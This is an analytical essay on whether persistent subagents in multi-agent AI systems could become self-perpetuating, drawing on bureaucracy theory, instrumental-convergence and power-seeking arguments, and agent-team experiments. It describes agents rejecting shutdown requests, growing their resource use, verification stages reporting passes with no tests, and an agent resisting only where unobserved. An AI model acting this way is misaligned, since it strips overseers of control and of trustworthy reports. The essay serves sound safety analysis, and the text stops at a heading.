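# Will persistent subagents in multi-agent AI systems become self-perpetuating?

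## What persistent subagents are and what self-perpetuation would look like

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model plans a step, acts (it might search a folder, edit a file or run a program), reads the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes an agent from a simple prompt by this loop. Many AI systems now combine several agents, with one dividing a large task, handing the parts to subagents and collecting their results. In the common coding tools, subagents stop once they have delivered their part, but some agents persist by running for days, holding a standing role or leaving notes that later agents read. Persistent subagents might become self-perpetuating in the way critics of bureaucracy have long said government agencies do, by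 outliving their purpose, expanding their budgets and resisting closure.

### How an orchestrated system works

The orchestrator is the agent or program that divides a task. It starts other agents, called subagents, which report back to it. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of delegation, lists Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor as coding tools that support it.

An orchestrator starts a subagent mostly by writing it a brief. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system in which the orchestrator sets the subagent's role, instructions, background notes, files and model. The subagent cannot see the orchestrator's conversation, so it has to rely on the brief. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal assistants, the orchestrator receives a subagent's result but not the reasoning behind it. This keeps the orchestrator's context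 window, the text that a model can take into account at once, from filling up, but it also leaves the orchestrator with little information for judging whether a subagent's work is still worth doing.

Each subagent has tools, a budget and sometimes a memory. The tools determine which actions it can take. For example, a user might let a code reviewer read files but not change them. The budget is how many tokens, or how much computing time or money, the subagent may use. Tokens are the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill a model's work. *Create custom subagents*, in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, explains that a subagent's requests count towards the same usage limits as the user's main conversation, and that the subagent's definition can cap the number of turns it takes.

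Persistent memory means notes, files or logs that an agent writes and that it or later agents read. Without it, a new agent starts with only its brief. Claude Code can give a subagent a directory that persists across conversations. Each time the subagent starts, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, whichever comes first.

A run is an agent's continuous operation from start to termination. It can end when the agent finishes, when it reaches its turn limit, when a person or the orchestrator stops it, or when the program that hosts it closes. *Agent Team Work Zone* (Wang, 2026) notes that Codex closes a subagent's thread on completion. When a subagent reaches its turn limit, Claude Code returns the output marked as partial, and the main agent can resume the work. If the host program closes while a team of Claude Code agents is running, the user can bring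 back the lead agent but has to rebuild its teammates.

Some software has states between running and ended. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a system whose sessions can be running, idle or inactive, and which can restore an inactive session from disk. The system's agents also keep running after the user who started them disconnects.

### What makes a subagent persistent

A subagent is persistent if it keeps running, or keeps its role and memory, beyond the single task it was created for. Keeping the role and memory currently looks easier than keeping the subagent running. According to Wang, neither Claude Code nor Codex kept a standing team alive across sessions as of July 2026. Wang's own add-on for Claude Code does not either. Instead, each agent writes its role, current work, dead ends and unfinished commitments to a file, which a fresh agent reads to continue the work. Asking whether the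 "same" subagent has survived is then a bit like asking whether a government office is the same after its whole staff has turned over, since only the post and its files remain.

Other agents persist by watching for things to do. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story rather than an independent source, describes Devin, Cognition's coding agent. Devin can follow a Slack channel and join in on a problem without being tagged, or monitor a live system and investigate a spike. *Work Agents* (2026) says lasting delegation requires tracking open obligations, responding to later events, and rechecking earlier results against the current state of the work. An agent that neglects the rechecking could keep working toward a purpose that no longer applies.

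Agent teams are already large, but their longest continuous efforts last days or weeks, not years. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The helpers claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database. An earlier version of the proof had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days and roughly 6 billion output tokens. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe et al., 2026), a study of agents bargaining over computing time, cites a Cursor project in which hundreds of agents worked on a single codebase for weeks.

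The AI Village, a public experiment by the research initiative AI Digest, has lasted longer than any of these, though it runs for only part of each day. Kozobarich, who followed it as an outside observer, describes it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. It began with four agents running two hours a day and, a little over a year later, had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. The agents work on goals that last one to three weeks and carry memory files from session to session.

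These cases are not typical. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that few organisations deliberately connect their agents to one another, with coding tools the main exception. Few subagents have therefore run for long, and most of the evidence about them comes from shorter runs and experiments. There is some reason to expect problems when they do run longer. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers.

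### Three signs and three causes

Self-perpetuating behaviour is behaviour that makes its own continuation more likely, whether or not anyone intends it. The definition leaves out motive because it is much easier to observe what an agent did than why. Similarly, when Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces output that people would associate with planning if it came from a person. "Avoiding" and "claiming" have the same limited sense here.

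Three observable signs would count:

- **Avoiding termination.** The agent acts in ways that delay or prevent the end of its run or its role.
- **Claiming more resources over time.** Its use of tokens, computing time or money, or its requests for them, grow faster than its work does.
- **Passing habits or projects to successors.** Later agents keep up its way of working, or continue work that it began, because of what it left behind.

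A subagent that runs for six months because the job takes six months is doing what its operator wanted, so a long run alone is not a sign of self-perpetuation.

The same signs can have quite different causes, one of which is the agent's own aims. An agent instructed to keep tests passing cannot do so once someone stops it, so it may treat shutdown as an obstacle to the task even if it does not fear shutdown.

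Selection among subagents could produce the signs of self-perpetuation even if no subagent aims to survive. Suppose a company runs fifty subagents and its engineers periodically close those that seem useless. The ones that file frequent reports look busy, so the engineers keep them and copy their definitions and notes into new projects. After a few rounds, most of the company's subagents file frequent reports, although none of them acted to survive. Selection could also favour subagents that rarely report, if engineers close the noisy ones and overlook the rest.

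The remaining cause is that the people in charge neglect the agent or are attached to it. The engineer who started it may have changed jobs, the bill may be too small to notice, or somebody may like the morning summary. An agent that keeps running purely because of neglect does nothing to keep itself running, so it is not strictly perpetuating itself, though it can look much the same from the outside.

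An agent may persist for more than one of these reasons, but each should be detectable with a different test. If the agent's own aims are a cause, its behaviour should change when it learns that someone is about to stop it. If selection is a cause, the agents that survived should differ from the full set of agents that were started. Persistence caused by neglect should largely disappear once a named person has to decide every month whether to renew the agent.

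### A test watcher after six months

Suppose a team is preparing a new version of a program in June. The team's orchestrator starts a subagent to run the project's tests after every change, report any failures, and stop when the new version is out. The team releases the version in July, but the subagent is still running in December.

The watcher's age alone needs explaining. Claude Code has repeating prompts for jobs like checking on a long build, and they expire after seven days, according to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*. A watcher that has lasted six months either runs on a platform without such a limit or has been renewed about 25 times. The log should show what renewed it. The case looks like neglect if the team's own forgotten script did, and more like the first sign if the watcher renewed itself.

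**Avoiding termination.** In Claude Code's team mode, a teammate may approve a shutdown request or reject it with an explanation. Suppose the watcher rejected one in August because two tests were failing intermittently, and another in September for a different reason. It used an option that its designers gave it, and it may have been right about the tests, even though the refusals look bad.

Other entries can resemble survival but have ordinary causes. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes several examples. Teammates finish their current request or tool call before shutting down, which can take a while. Once the whole team is idle, its members disappear from the display after 30 seconds but keep running, so a user may think they have gone. A message from the lead agent restarts a stopped teammate within the same session. Claude's desktop app also runs a missed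 scheduled task once when the computer wakes, and Anthropic warns that a 9 a.m. task might run at 11 p.m. An innocent explanation would be less plausible if the watcher kept refusing for changing reasons, or if it accepted requests to pause and refused only those that would end its role permanently.

**Claiming more resources.** Suppose the watcher used 200,000 tokens a week in June and two million in December. It used to run only the tests that a change affected, but now it runs all of them, has started two subagents of its own and maintains a dashboard. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as the project having ten times as many tests. Or a default prompt may have instructed it to look for work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code supplies a built-in maintenance prompt when a user sets up a repeating loop without one.

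Or the watcher may have no good way to tell when it is done. Kozobarich describes asking agents in the AI Village how they might use a tool for getting humans to do physical tasks. The agents settled on a scavenger hunt, and within five minutes they had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, an analytics dashboard and a schedule across 24 time zones. Each addition made sense given the one before. But a model in the Village that was struggling with broken sessions made the opposite mistake, repeatedly quitting 80 minutes early. Agents that err in both directions seem to lack a reliable way to judge when a task is finished, which is different from having a drive to continue.

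The team could check the watcher by dividing its token use by the number of tests and code changes, then giving the same job to a new subagent with empty notes. If the new subagent does equally good work with a tenth of the tokens, something that built up over the six months explains the difference. The comparison would not show which of the three causes it was.

A subagent can pass on habits through its notes. In October the team switches to a newer model. The new watcher follows its predecessor's notes, running every test twice and updating the dashboard daily. The second run was added because of a fault that an engineer fixed in August.

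Memory is meant to carry things over, and Anthropic suggests that users ask a subagent to save what it has learned after completing a task. An inherited habit becomes a problem only when it no longer serves the principal, the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts. A successor may have trouble noticing this. Agents in the Village condense their memory files when these grow too long, and Kozobarich found that after enough summaries only the conclusion remains. The new watcher would find the rule about running tests twice but no mention of the fault behind it.

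Habits can also spread between agents that run at the same time. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents began calling independent reviewers "cold hands" and soon used the phrase without explaining it. He also notes that agents in the July 2026 OpenAI incident developed their own coordination rules. There is little doubt, then, that agents pick up conventions from one another, but this doesn't establish that those conventions keep agents or their projects going after they are no longer needed.

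### Three views of what will happen

The bureaucratic view holds that groups of agents will grow much as government offices do, because divided work, other people's money and weak oversight have similar effects whether people or agents do the work. The goal-pursuit view holds that capable individual agents will tend to try to keep running, because almost any goal is easier to reach that way. The sceptical view holds that the comparison with bureaucracies fails, because agents have no salaries, careers or political allies, and their operators can stop or reset them at will.

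The views differ most sharply on termination. The goal-pursuit view predicts that agents will resist it even when they work alone and nobody has told them to resist. Sceptics expect resistance only where instructions or training have introduced it, and the bureaucratic view does not require resistance at all. The bureaucratic view does require an agent's resource use to rise with age even when its workload does not, which sceptics doubt will happen in any lasting way. The views also differ on whether successors will continue projects that no longer serve anyone, or drop them as soon as an operator clears the notes. Finally, they differ on who keeps old agents running. If it is mostly inattentive people, an expiry date might be nearly enough, but if it is the agents themselves, someone has to enforce the limit from outside.

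## The case that groups of AI agents will grow like bureaucracies

The strongest version of the bureaucratic view makes no claim about what agents want. It holds that an office becomes entrenched because of how it organises work. When a manager delegates a task, the people doing it learn things the manager does not know, and they divide it so that each of them sees only a part. Eventually nobody above them can tell how much of the work is necessary, and closing any piece of it looks risky. Ambitious officials speed this up, but it would happen without them. Orchestrators also delegate and divide work, and their subagents know things that they do not, so groups of agents should become entrenched for the same reasons.

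The view draws on theories of bureaucracy that Parkinson, Merton, Downs and Niskanen published between 1940 and 1971. All four theories rely to some extent on human motives, such as the hope of promotion, so the comparison with agents depends on how much of each theory still holds without those motives.

### Officials who make work for each other

The British historian C. Northcote Parkinson (1955) proposed his law in a satirical essay for *The Economist*. The essay imagines a civil servant, A, who feels overworked. A could resign, share the job with a colleague, or ask for two subordinates. He would lose his pension if he resigned, and a colleague would be a rival for promotion, so he asks for subordinates. He needs two because one would soon be almost his equal. When these two also feel overworked, each gets two assistants, and seven people now do what A once did alone.

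All seven are busy because they make work for each other. An incoming letter passes through all of them, with drafts, amendments and consultations, before A sends the reply he would have written by himself. Parkinson's evidence was the staff of the Admiralty, which grew from 2,000 officials in 1914 to 3,569 in 1928 while the navy lost a third of its men and two-thirds of its ships. He concluded, satirically, that a department's staff grows by between 5.17 and 6.56 per cent a year however much work there is.

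The first half of this story depends on A's wish to protect his career, and an agent has no career. But an agent may still add subordinates when a job outgrows its context window. A subagent with the right tools can start subagents of its own, which report to it by default, so the group grows downwards, as it did under A.

The second half of Parkinson's mechanism, in which officials make work for each other, can operate among agents without any motive, because agents produce text that other agents have to read. If every member of a group of n agents can write to every other member, there are n(n − 1)/2 channels between them, so going from 3 agents to 15 raises the number of channels from 3 to 105. If 14 subagents write only to one orchestrator, there are 14 channels. This half of the mechanism is therefore a much bigger problem for groups whose members review and consult one another than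 for subagents that report to an orchestrator and stop.

### Rules that outlive their reasons

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton used the term "displacement of goals" for the way officials come to value rules for their own sake. An organisation needs its officials to act predictably, so it trains them to follow rules closely. They then keep applying the rules in situations the rules' writers did not foresee, where the discipline that usually makes the office reliable makes it fail. Merton thought that careers reinforced this attachment to rules, because people who depend on seniority and a pension have good reason to be cautious.

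This mechanism probably applies to agents better than the others do. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a subagent receives its instructions but often not the reasons for them. Even without a career to protect, the new test watcher kept running every test twice after the reason for doing so had gone.

But such a rule should not last as long in an agent as it did in Merton's officials, who absorbed their rules over years. An engineer can delete a line from an agent's notes in seconds, so unless the habit comes from the model's training, an outdated rule should last only until somebody notices it.

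### How bureaus age

Downs (1967) described the life cycle of bureaus in *Inside Bureaucracy*. A new bureau must win enough outside support to secure its funding, a point Downs called the "initial survival threshold". After that, it may grow quickly and attract "climbers", officials who want promotion. When growth slows, the climbers leave for better prospects elsewhere, and those who stay are mostly "conservers", who want to keep what they have. Meanwhile, rules accumulate, leaders give more thought to preserving the bureau, and the groups it serves come to depend on it. Downs expected older bureaus to be harder to close as a result.

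Agents may accumulate subordinates, tools and rules as bureaucracies do, although climbers and conservers have no obvious counterpart among them, since copies of a model do not leave for better jobs. By December the test watcher has two subagents, a dashboard and a file of rules, and other agents may have started to rely on its reports. Each of these gives somebody a reason to hesitate before shutting the test watcher down.

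If Downs's theory applies to subagents, we would expect operators to close old ones less often than new ones. But that pattern alone would not show that any subagent had become entrenched. Suppose a company starts with 40 useful subagents, which it never closes, and 40 useless ones, of which it closes half each month. It closes 20 of 80 (25 per cent) in the first month, 10 of 60 (17 per cent) in the second, and 5 of 50 (10 per cent) in the third. The rate falls because useful subagents make up a growing share of those left, even though no subagent has become harder to close.

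### Niskanen's budget model

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked on defence analysis, turned the complaint about growing bureaus into a model. He published a first version in his paper *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and a fuller one in his book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). The political scientists Miller and Moe call the book the most influential work blaming bureaucracy for overextended government.

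In the model, a sponsor, such as a legislature, pays a bureau to produce some quantity of output, Q. The simplest version assumes that:

- the sponsor values the output at aQ − bQ², so each further unit is worth less than the one before;
- each unit costs the bureau at least c to produce;
- the bureau knows both the sponsor's valuation and its own costs, while the sponsor does not know the costs;
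- the bureau offers a fixed amount of output for a fixed budget, which the sponsor can only accept or refuse;
- the head of the bureau wants the largest possible budget, but has to deliver what the bureau promised.

A well-informed sponsor would choose the output that maximizes value minus cost, or aQ − bQ² − cQ. This surplus peaks where one more unit is worth exactly what it costs, so a − 2bQ = c, which gives Q = (a − c)/2b. With a = 100, b = 1 and c = 60, the efficient output is 20. The sponsor gets 1,600 of value for a cost of 1,200, a surplus of 400.

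The bureau can instead ask for a budget equal to the full value, aQ − bQ², because a sponsor that cannot see the costs will accept any package that is worth at least its price. The budget grows with output, and the bureau keeps raising output until the budget only just covers the costs, which happens when aQ − bQ² = cQ, or Q = (a − c)/b. With the same numbers, the output is 40, twice the efficient amount, and both the value and the cost are 2,400.

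| Output | Value to the sponsor | Minimum cost | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 300 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 3,000 | −500 |

At an output of 40, the bureau has spent the whole surplus from the early units on later units that cost more than they are worth. The fortieth unit costs 60 and is worth only 21. An auditor would still find nothing wrong, because the bureau produces every unit as cheaply as possible.

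If costs are low enough, the bureau also wastes money in the ordinary sense. The sponsor's total valuation peaks at an output of 50, so the bureau has no reason to produce more. If each unit costs 40 instead of 60, the bureau collects 2,500 for 50 units it could produce for 2,000, and it wastes the other 500. Niskanen argued that such a bureau has no incentive to reveal its minimum costs, or even to find out what they are.

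In the model, bureaus also overreact to change. If a rises by 10, the efficient output rises by 5 but the bureau's rises by 10. A fall of 10 in the unit cost has the same effect. If subagents behaved like this, cheaper tokens would increase their excess output.

But Niskanen acknowledges that his 1968 paper leaves out time. It predicts that a bureau will be too large, not that it will grow as it ages. For a subagent to claim more resources every month, something else would have to change, such as the price of tokens or the value its orchestrator assigns to the work.

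At an output of 40, the sponsor is no better off with the bureau than without it, so it has little reason to defend it. Niskanen expected the pressure to keep the bureau going to come mainly from the bureau itself and its suppliers. For a subagent, the main supplier would be the company that sells the tokens.

### Which assumptions hold for a subagent

Suppose the test watcher tells its orchestrator every week how many tokens it needs. The assumption about hidden costs then partly holds. The orchestrator, or the program that hosts it, can count the tokens the watcher used but cannot easily determine how many the job required. Niskanen warned that a sponsor may similarly be unable to work out a bureau's minimum costs from its budget and output. The orchestrator can, however, give the same brief to a second subagent and compare the two. Niskanen thought this kind of competition would make bureaus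 fairly efficient. Two copies of the same model may overestimate in the same way, so a comparison with a different model would be more informative.

Niskanen's description of the sponsor fits an orchestrator fairly well. In his 1971 model, according to the textbook chapter *Inefficiency of Bureaucracy* (2003), politicians have little incentive to promote efficiency and little ability to judge whether a budget is too high. An orchestrator also spends somebody else's money, and unless its instructions mention cost, it has no particular reason to question a subagent's request.

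All-or-nothing offers are mostly unrealistic, because an orchestrator can pay for ten units, look at the result and decide whether to pay for more. It can also keep its valuation secret, ask the subagent for a price per unit, and only then decide how much to buy. At a price p it buys until another unit is worth only p, so Q = (100 − p)/2, and the subagent's budget is p(100 − p)/2. Above a price of 50, that budget shrinks as the price rises. A subagent whose costs are 60 per unit therefore gets the largest budget that covers its costs by quoting exactly 60, and the orchestrator buys the efficient 20 units. A subagent with costs below 50 would still overcharge, by quoting 50. All-or-nothing offers remain realistic for jobs that are useless when half done, such as moving a database.

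The desire for a large budget looks like the weakest assumption. Niskanen based it on things that tend to grow with a bureau's budget, including salary, reputation, power and patronage, and a subagent gains none of these. But a subagent could overspend without wanting a large budget. If it only tries to do its job as well as possible, and nobody counts its spending against it, it will continue as long as another unit adds any value, until output reaches 50. The work then costs 3,000 and is worth 2,500, a worse result than that of Niskanen's bureau. This seems to be the best argument that agents could overspend without ambition, although it depends on agents being that indifferent to cost.

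### What experiments with groups of agents have found

The AI studies that support this view show groups of agents failing at their work in ways common in large offices. None shows self-perpetuation, but each experiment covered a single project or incident and did not test whether the agents would carry on once their work was no longer needed.

Jeremy McEntire, head of engineering at the holiday rental company Wander, argues in his preprint *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (2026) that organisations fail in the same ways whether their members are people or machines. The AI agents he describes failed even though, as CIO's *True multi-agent collaboration doesn’t work* (2026) quotes him, they had "No career incentives. No ego. No politics."

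McEntire explains his design most fully in Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*. He had four arrangements of agents build the same backend of seven small services. All used the same model, had a budget of $50 and were scored against a rubric he had registered in advance. The first was a single agent. In the second, a coordinator delegated to workers. In the third, eight agents worked at the same time and coordinated only through shared files and other material. The fourth was a pipeline modelled on a corporate software department, with specialised agents for each stage and reviews between stages.

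The single agent scored 28 out of 28. The coordinator's team reached 64 per cent, the eight agents with shared material 32 per cent and the pipeline zero, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. The 28 is probably the number of items on the rubric, because McEntire speaks of one task in the interview, although the magazine describes 28 separate programming tasks. If so, each arrangement may have been tried only once, which would make it hard to separate the effect of the arrangement from luck.

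McEntire's accounts of the pipeline's spending also conflict. *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace* says the pipeline spent its whole $50 budget on planning. In the interview, he says it spent $1.90 on five planning stages and then stopped making progress. The second account is more specific and seems more likely to be right. Under that account, the pipeline is a poor example of a growing bureau, because it left 96 per cent of its budget unspent and Niskanen's bureau would have spent it all.

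McEntire's other observations fit the older theories better. Reviewers in a pipeline rejected code four times and raised 69 objections, none of which identified a verifiable error. Nine verification stages reported that the tests had passed when there were no tests to run. This is close to what Merton called the displacement of goals, because the agents completed the verification step without verifying anything.

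McEntire also estimates how much of a group's effort goes into coordination. When every agent can talk to every other, the share rises from 25.5 per cent with three agents to 69.4 per cent with fifteen. When all communication goes through a central agent, the share rises by only about half a percentage point per added agent. He reports that the share does not vary at all with the capability of the AI model. That result is more likely to come from a formula that leaves capability out than from measurements, so these figures are probably best read as a mathematical model of coordination effort.

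McEntire is also unclear about what causes the failures. The preprint attributes them to structure, but his article says that AI learned them from the records of human organisations in its training data. If the failures are learned, better training could remove them, but if they are structural, they would remain however good the models became.

Other evidence suggests that any structural problem depends heavily on the task. Fortune (2025) reports a Google study in which using several agents cut performance by 39 to 70 per cent on one kind of task, apparently because coordination used up a limited token budget. On financial analysis, where agents could work on different steps in parallel, groups did much better than single agents. The thousand agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem coordinated through shared material, roughly the arrangement that scored 32 per cent in McEntire's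 test.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the failures found in 1,642 records of agents at work into problems that all organisations face, and reports an almost perfect fit. This is weak evidence that agents and people fail for the same reasons, because categories broad enough to cover every organisation would fit most failures. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) argues more modestly that groups of agents only partly resemble human organisations.

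The most careful experiment concerns ethics. Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer was harmful (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026). Ten were consulting projects based on real enforcement cases, each run 15 times. The other two were software projects, each run 50 times; one was a news recommender whose most popular articles were false.

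Teams built on Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. In the consulting projects, the teams scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, but excluding refusals still left a gap of 2.27 points. Human raters, who did not rely on the AI grader's scores, also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

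The transcripts suggest that dividing the work was a cause. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow ones, such as financial projections, did their part without considering them. When some agents objected or refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. This is the closest the study comes to self-perpetuation, since a project continued despite objections that might have ended it if one agent had been in charge. But the project continued only until the team had written its proposal, and the main results do not cover whether the agents themselves outlast their task or use more resources over time.

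The study also contains evidence against the structural view. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams and found that the ethics gap did not depend strongly on team size, roles or reporting lines. Changing the model mattered more. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the consulting projects and almost vanished in a hospital software project, but it did not shrink for the news recommender. GPT models showed no consistent gap. A defender of the structural view could reply that all 90 teams divided their work, so the study never varied division of work, the feature that matters most. Even so, structure alone does not determine the result, because a better model nearly removed the effect in two of the three settings.

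Rohit Krishnan's simulation, described in Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, shows a mistake persisting rather than an agent. Five agents at a fictional service company, including a finance controller and an engineering lead, dealt with an outage at an important customer. Each agent summarised the cause to suit its own role, and the next worked from that summary. By the sixth round, the decision that had caused the problem was missing from the company's records. The billing system showed the outage clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough for the company to owe the customer a credit and a review.

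All five agents received decisive evidence in the fifth round, but they wrote five more reports without changing the record. A single agent given the same scenario did not make this mistake. Krishnan says he had to search for a setting that produced the effect, and he does not report how often it occurred, so the simulation shows that such drift is possible but not that it is common. In several of the versions that failed, all the agents could read the same lasting memo. Every agent could see the decisive evidence, so hidden information cannot be the whole explanation. It seems to have mattered more that each agent was responsible for only part of the record, and none was responsible for whether the whole record was true.

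## The case that agents pursuing goals will try to keep running

The bureaucratic view applies only when several agents divide their work. Under the goal-pursuit view, trouble is likely even with a single subagent that has one job, because the problem would come from the agent's aims or the process that produced them. A capable agent might try to keep running because it works out that it cannot reach its goal once someone has stopped it. It might also keep running without reasoning this way, because training and its operators favoured agents that kept running.

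### Why different goals give the same reason to survive

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2009) that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on a particular design as it learned and improved itself. He expected such systems to have "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he summarized the case for self-protection using the example of a machine built to play chess well. The machine cannot play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

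In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is one of these goals, because an agent whose goal extends some way into the future can often do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then. This gives the agent a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself.

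Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He claims only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree". His argument leads to a testable prediction that more intelligent agents should be more likely to notice that they have a reason to survive and act on it.

Bostrom qualifies this argument. Software can move between machines and copy itself exactly, so the survival of one particular copy need not be important to an agent. It matters more that something with the same goal carries on. If the test watcher's goal is that the tests keep passing, it has little reason to object when a newer model takes over its notes and its job, but much more reason to object when an engineer decides that nobody needs the tests. On this reading, the goal-pursuit view predicts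 that agents will pass projects to successors at least as strongly as it predicts that they will avoid termination.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument using Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

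Their result on shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an endless future. Only the state where such an agent ends up matters, because rewards earned on the way there add nothing to the long-run average. Suppose an agent can end up in shutdown or settle permanently in state A or state B, and the three states are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, so avoiding it is optimal in the other four, or two-thirds of cases. If the agent could settle in any of 99 states besides shutdown, avoiding shutdown would be optimal in 99 per cent of cases.

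Turner and colleagues proved a general form of this. If an agent can settle in at least one state other than shutdown, then among all the ways of reshuffling a reward function's rewards across states, those that favour ending up in shutdown never outnumber those that favour ending up elsewhere. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can reach only the "game over" state by going one way, but thousands of outcomes by going the other. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

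The theorem gives weaker support to the claim that agents will claim resources. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an optimal agent would do from a given state, averaged across many reward functions. They only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gain power by accumulating resources. They give a small environment in which the move that leads to more power is optimal with a probability of one-third, because for most reward functions it is a detour. Of the three signs of self-perpetuation, avoiding termination therefore has the strongest mathematical support.

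Even that part is difficult to apply to a language model. The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues point out that trained agents are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their environment, but still expect the main conclusions to carry over.

The word "most" is a bigger problem, because the theorem counts every reshuffling of rewards equally and developers do not choose rewards by shuffling them. In the example with three states, a developer who makes shutdown worth 3 gets an agent that shuts down. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but answer that it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but the theorem does not prove this claim about engineering.

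Developers use rewards to adjust a model during training, but that does not mean the finished model pursues reward, or maximises anything else, when it runs somebody's tests. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on versions of OpenAI's o3 taken from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

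In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions the thesis by using decision theory to ask what rational agents would do if their desires were chosen at random. Gallow finds that rationality biases such agents towards certain choices, including ones that leave less to chance and ones that preserve their present desires. The result on desires agrees with Bostrom. But a bias towards some kinds of choice is not enough to predict that a particular agent, given a particular job, will resist being stopped.

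### Standing roles and finite tasks

The longer an agent's job lasts, the more it would gain by surviving. Suppose an agent does one unit of useful work a day, and each evening there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody terminates it. If the role has no end date, the agent can expect to do 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … units, which adds up to 1/0.05, or 20. Cutting the daily risk to 1 per cent would raise the total to 1/0.01, or 100 units.

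If the job takes only three days, the agent's expected total is 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 = 2.85 units at a 5 per cent risk and 2.97 at 1 per cent. Reducing the risk therefore adds about 0.12 units in the short task, compared with 80 in the standing role.

| Length of the role | Expected work at 5% daily risk | Expected work at 1% daily risk | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | 2.85 | 2.97 | 0.12 |
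| 7 days | 6.03 | 6.79 | 0.76 |
| 30 days | 15.71 | 26.03 | 10.32 |
| No end date | 20 | 100 | 80 |

If reducing the risk took half a day of effort, it would not be worthwhile in a three-day task, would be barely worthwhile in a seven-day one, and would be hugely worthwhile in a standing role. The three-day figure is slightly too low for jobs that are useless when half done, but an agent that gets all three units only by finishing still gains only about 0.23.

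The incentive to keep running therefore depends on how someone defined the agent's role as well as on how capable the agent is. The goal "Keep the tests passing" has no end. If the goal is instead "Run the tests after each change until the new version is out, then stop", the agent has nothing to gain from running after the release. The agent also needs a way to tell that it has finished. "Make sure there are no bugs left" could keep it running as long as a standing role would, because it may never be able to confirm that it has found every bug.

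The standing role also looks less worrying if somebody will replace the agent. An agent that survives the evening can expect to do another 20 units of work. If its goal is that the work gets done, and a replacement would start after one idle day, termination means losing only one unit. If its goal is to do the work itself, or if it expects no replacement, termination means losing all 20. This example puts numbers on Bostrom's point about copies, and it suggests that the instructions for a standing role should name the outcome but not who is to produce it.

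Resistance can also backfire. If refusing a shutdown request made operators suspicious and raised the daily risk of shutdown from 5 to 10 per cent, the agent's expected work would fall from 20 units to 10. An agent that reasoned well would then cooperate, or would resist only where it expected nobody to notice.

All of this describes an agent that adds up its future work and acts on the total. Turner and colleagues assume something similar, since their agent maximises average reward over an endless future and so is in effect always in a standing role. It is not obvious that any current subagent makes such a calculation.

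### Selection without any plan to survive

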